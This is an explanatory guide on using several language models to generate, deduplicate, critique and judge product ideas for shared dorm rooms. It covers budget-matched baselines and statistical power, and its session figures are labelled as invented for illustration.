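To test for conformity, the curator can give a judge the same list of finalists in ten fresh sessions and, in five of those sessions, add a made-up comment such as "Several people on the team seem to be leaning toward the charger lamp." If the lamp ranks higher in those five sessions than in the other five, the judge is responding to a comment that contains no evidence about the lamp. The curator should then stop showing the judge other agents' opinions before it votes.

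## A worked session and a test of whether it helped

This example follows the dormitory brief from a list of problems to a chosen product. The session's counts and scores are invented for illustration, while figures with a named source are real.

### Five problems and 200 ideas

The curator asks students and residence advisers what annoys them about shared rooms, then writes down five problems:

1. One roommate sleeps while the other studies.
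2. Wet towels have nowhere to dry.
3. Food disappears from the shared refrigerator.
4. Nobody can make a private phone call.
5. Charging cables don't reach the top bunk.

Four models from different companies each get every problem in a fresh session. In each session, the model lists ten products priced under $50 and describes each in at most 80 words, without access to the other sessions' lists. The 20 sessions produce 200 ideas. Each session lists ten ideas because sessions that produced only one idea gave the least varied pool in *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*.

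A program saves the prompts, model versions, raw lists, token counts and costs. It also gives each idea a code that hides its source. If the lists for two problems contain mostly the same products, such as curtains for both studying and phone calls, the problems overlap and the curator should replace one of them.

### Removing duplicates

In *StructSim*, Yang, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) asked 12 engineers which of two product ideas was more like a third. Embeddings of the whole text matched the engineers' majority choice 52 percent of the time, which is close to chance. A method that compared the ideas' purpose, mechanism and implementation separately matched it 87 percent of the time. The researchers designed the sets of three to vary these features separately, so everyday duplicates are probably easier for embeddings to catch.

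For this session, a model writes down the need each idea meets and how the product works. Software puts ideas that match on both side by side, and the curator decides whether to merge them. Yang and colleagues tested a more complex method and found that it worked better than merely telling a judge to consider the same features. A narrower question is safer for automatic deletion. The question in the *MuseScorer* (2025) prompt is whether an idea is "a very obviously rephrased version" of an earlier one.

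Suppose 140 ideas remain, between 22 and 33 for each problem. The program keeps every merged version and records which models proposed it. If only ten of the forty ideas for a problem survive, generating more will probably add little, so the curator should reword the problem or add context, such as a student's account of a typical evening. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), a model generated 4,000 ideas per topic, and only 200 were left after the researchers removed any idea with a similarity above 0.8 to an earlier one. That cutoff probably removed some distinct ideas, but the number of new ideas clearly leveled off.

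### One round of critique

A fresh session reads each idea on its own and names one fault that someone could check, such as a price above $50. Another session then revises the idea. For example, one idea is a towel rail that clamps to the bed frame. The first session points out that the clamp fits only round posts, and the second replaces the clamp with a strap.

The limits on what the critic sees and does are based on *The Interaction Tax* (Ann, Liu and Tan, 2026), which tested teams of models on 11 optimization problems that software could score. After agents read one another's complete solutions, the average distance between their solutions fell from 0.315 to 0.229. Critique helped when the fault was easy to find. Teams of different models that criticized one another reached a valid solution in all ten runs on a problem with a simple weight limit, but in no run on a problem where violations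 were hard to spot. On problems where almost any answer earned a partial score, the first round of critique made the solution worse in 17 of 30 runs. Product ideas have no exact score, so these results may not fully carry over.

The curator saves the original and revised versions of every idea and measures the pool's diversity before and after the critique. Suppose the average cosine distance drops from 0.74 to 0.66, and the curator finds that 31 of the revised products now come with a phone app. The curator should then keep a revision only if it fixes the fault the critic named, and restore the original otherwise. To check whether writing style caused the drop, the curator can have a model reword the original ideas without changing their content. If the distance falls as much, style is the likely cause.

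### Two judges

The judges come from two companies that supplied none of the generators. They compare ideas in pairs, and only within the same problem. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) gives a good reason for both choices. A judge picked the best of four chatbot answers to each of 5,000 prompts. Its scores correlated with the reference ratings at 0.47 overall, but its picks achieved only 21 percent of the improvement that perfect selection would have brought over random choice. Much of the overall correlation came from differences between prompts. Among answers to the same prompt, the correlation was only 0.27, and the judge gave both answers the same score in 67 percent of pairs. In a test with two answers per prompt, comparing them directly raised the share of the possible improvement achieved from 21 to 61 percent.

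The judges compare each idea with four others. Each judge sees every pair in both orders, and if its verdict changes with the order, the pair counts as a tie, as *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends. The shortlist of 20 ideas contains each judge's two favorites for each problem, with the next-ranked ideas replacing any duplicates. Picking the best of many ideas is harder for the judges than deciding between two, so they don't choose the winner. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) found that judges were less accurate when they had to identify the one sound piece of research among several flawed ones.

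The program then counts where each judge's 20 highest-ranked ideas came from, four for each problem:

| Generator | Distinct ideas in the pool | Judge 1's top 20 | Judge 2's top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 38 | 11 | 5 |
| Model B | 36 | 4 | 6 |
| Model C | 35 | 3 | 5 |
| Model D | 31 | 2 | 4 |

If judge 1 had picked at random, model A would have taken 11 or more of the 20 places less than 1 percent of the time. Either model A's ideas are better or the judge favors them. To find out, the curator rates ten of A's ideas and ten others without knowing which are which. If A's ideas rate no higher, the curator replaces judge 1 and repeats the screening.

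### Reading the shortlist and five rejected ideas

The curator reads the 20 shortlisted ideas and five drawn at random from the 120 rejects, unlabeled and in random order. The curator marks each idea as worth developing or not before seeing which ones were shortlisted.

Checking five rejects will usually reveal a very bad screening, but it can't show that the screening was good. If 53 of the 120 rejects were worth developing, a random sample of five would include none of them about 5 percent of the time. The curator should therefore combine the results of several sessions. If 30 rejects sampled from six similar sessions include no good ideas, probably fewer than 10 percent of all the rejects are good.

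Suppose the curator likes seven ideas on the shortlist and one of the five rejects, a padded hood for private phone calls. This prompts the curator to read another 20 rejects and like two of them. Three good ideas out of 25 is 12 percent, which suggests that the 120 rejects contain about 14. The judges did better than chance, since 35 percent of their picks were good, but they may have rejected twice as many good ideas as they kept. For a single product, the missed ideas matter only if one of them is better than the best on the shortlist. For a portfolio, the curator should make the shortlist longer.

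The curator chooses the towel rail over the phone hood because a factory can make it for less, and writes down that reason. The session has produced a usable idea, but it hasn't shown that four models were better than one.

### A baseline with the same budget

The baseline is the single model that the curator picks as best based on earlier briefs. It gets the same five problems, with four fresh sessions per problem and ten ideas per session, so it also produces 200 ideas. These then go through the same duplicate removal and critique, and to the same judges and curator.

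Giving the baseline only the generation step would be unfair, because most of the work happens later:

| Step | Model calls |
|---|---|
| Generating 200 ideas | 20 |
| Describing each idea's need and mechanism | 200 |
| Criticizing and revising 140 ideas | 280 |
| Judging 280 pairs, in both orders, with two judges | 1,120 |

*PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) gives a rule for comparing a team with a single model when their budgets differ. A claim that the team is better requires a single model that had at least as much of every resource the comparison set out to match, such as tokens or money. To claim that the team brings no gain, it is enough to show that a single model did as well with no more of those resources. So if the single model uses fewer tokens or less money per idea, the curator should let it use the difference for more reasoning or more ideas before concluding that the team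 did better.

Applying the rule can change the result. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi reexamined nine published studies containing 123 comparisons in which a team had beaten a single attempt by one model. In 53 of them, the advantage disappeared when the single model could make several attempts and combine them. In *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026), a team with two to three times the computing budget of a single agent got the same score, 0.739. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) found that single agents did at least as well as teams when both could use the same number of reasoning tokens. Most of the tasks in these studies had checkable answers, and a more varied pool is less valuable for such tasks than for brainstorming.

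The comparison should answer three questions separately:

- **Which setup led to the better choice?** The curator picks one idea from each setup's shortlist without knowing which setup it came from, and raters compare the two.
- **Which setup had better ideas on average?** Raters score a random sample from each pool, taken before the judges screen it.
- **Which pool was more varied?** The curator measures samples of equal size with the same embedding model.

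A weak fourth model could lower the average and still supply the best product, and a single combined score would hide that.

### How many comparisons it takes

Suppose the four-model setup really does produce the better chosen idea 60 percent of the time. One comparison is one brief that both setups carry through to a final choice. To have an 80 percent chance of telling 60 percent from 50 percent, with a two-sided test at the 5 percent level, the curator needs *n* comparisons:

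*n* = [(1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) / (0.6 − 0.5)]² ≈ 194

The 1.96 comes from the 5 percent level and the 0.84 from the 80 percent chance of detection. With 194 comparisons, the four-model setup would have to win about 111 before the result counted as reliable. The number needed depends heavily on the size of the advantage:

| True win rate | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| 55% | 783 |
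| 60% | 194 |
| 65% | 85 |
| 70% | 47 |
| 80% | 20 |

The comparisons have to be independent. Ten raters' votes on the same two products count as fewer than ten independent comparisons, because a good product will win most of the votes. If the votes have a correlation of 0.3, they count as 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.3), or about 2.7 independent comparisons, and the test still needs about 72 pairs of products. If a quarter of the comparisons end in a tie, it takes about 259 to get 194 verdicts.

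A small test can also produce a convincing but misleading result. In *How Much Coordination Gain Is Real?*, Kaliyev and Maryanskyy (2026) compared two ways for customer-service agents to share information about failed attempts. The agents had nothing to share on the first attempt at each task, so the two versions should have done equally well. In one run of 100 tasks, one version led by a statistically significant 18 percentage points, but in a second run it trailed by 3.

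Hardly anyone will run 194 briefs to choose a setup for one dormitory product. A company that develops products every month could collect the results over time. With 20 briefs, it could detect only a very large advantage.

### Errors that make a setup look better than it is

An unequal budget is the most common of these errors, and three others can survive even when the budgets match.

Choosing the best configuration after seeing the results, then testing it on those same results, can make it look better than the baseline when it isn't. Hu and colleagues' comparison of teams with single agents had this weakness. To measure the effect, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi simulated 20 designs that were no better than the baseline. Testing the winner on the results used to select it produced a false win 24.6 percent of the time, compared with 2.0 percent for a procedure that kept selection and testing separate.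 The curator should choose the models, personas and number of critique rounds using a few pilot briefs, then test that one design on new briefs. The curator should also choose the baseline model using the pilot briefs, because choosing it from the test results would bias the comparison in its favor.

The idea with the highest score is usually both good and lucky. If a judge's random errors vary as much as the ideas' real quality, about half of the winner's lead over the average is luck. A judge asked to confirm its own choice can repeat its mistake. Ann and colleagues let the agents see one scoring program while they worked, then scored the final solutions with a stricter one hidden from them. The two programs ranked the competing setups differently on three of nine tasks. For the dormitory products, the final raters should be students who took no part in the selection.

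**Rating polish.** Critique and revision can make an idea read better without improving the product. Rewriting every idea in the same plain style before rating, as Hu and colleagues did, reduces this problem. They also removed brand names and had the raters practice on 80 ideas per task first. A rewrite can drop the detail that made an idea work, so the curator should check a few against the originals. The curator can measure how much polish affects the ratings by showing the original and rewritten versions of each idea to different students, as *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* did.

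### When one model and one reader are enough

For a single brief with a modest budget, one strong model and one careful curator are a sensible default. The model can work on the same five problems and return eight ideas for each. The curator reads all forty, so the session needs no judges and no audit of rejected ideas. Discussion between agents is also hard to justify with a current reasoning model, since o3's results hardly depended on the protocol in the experiments by Hu and colleagues.

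A second model is worth adding if the first keeps returning the same few products after the curator has changed the problems. Judges are worth adding when there is too much for the curator to read. Even the 140 distinct ideas in the worked session come to at most 11,200 words, which the curator could read in less than an hour. Using judges would have taken 1,120 calls, and they might have rejected the phone hood.
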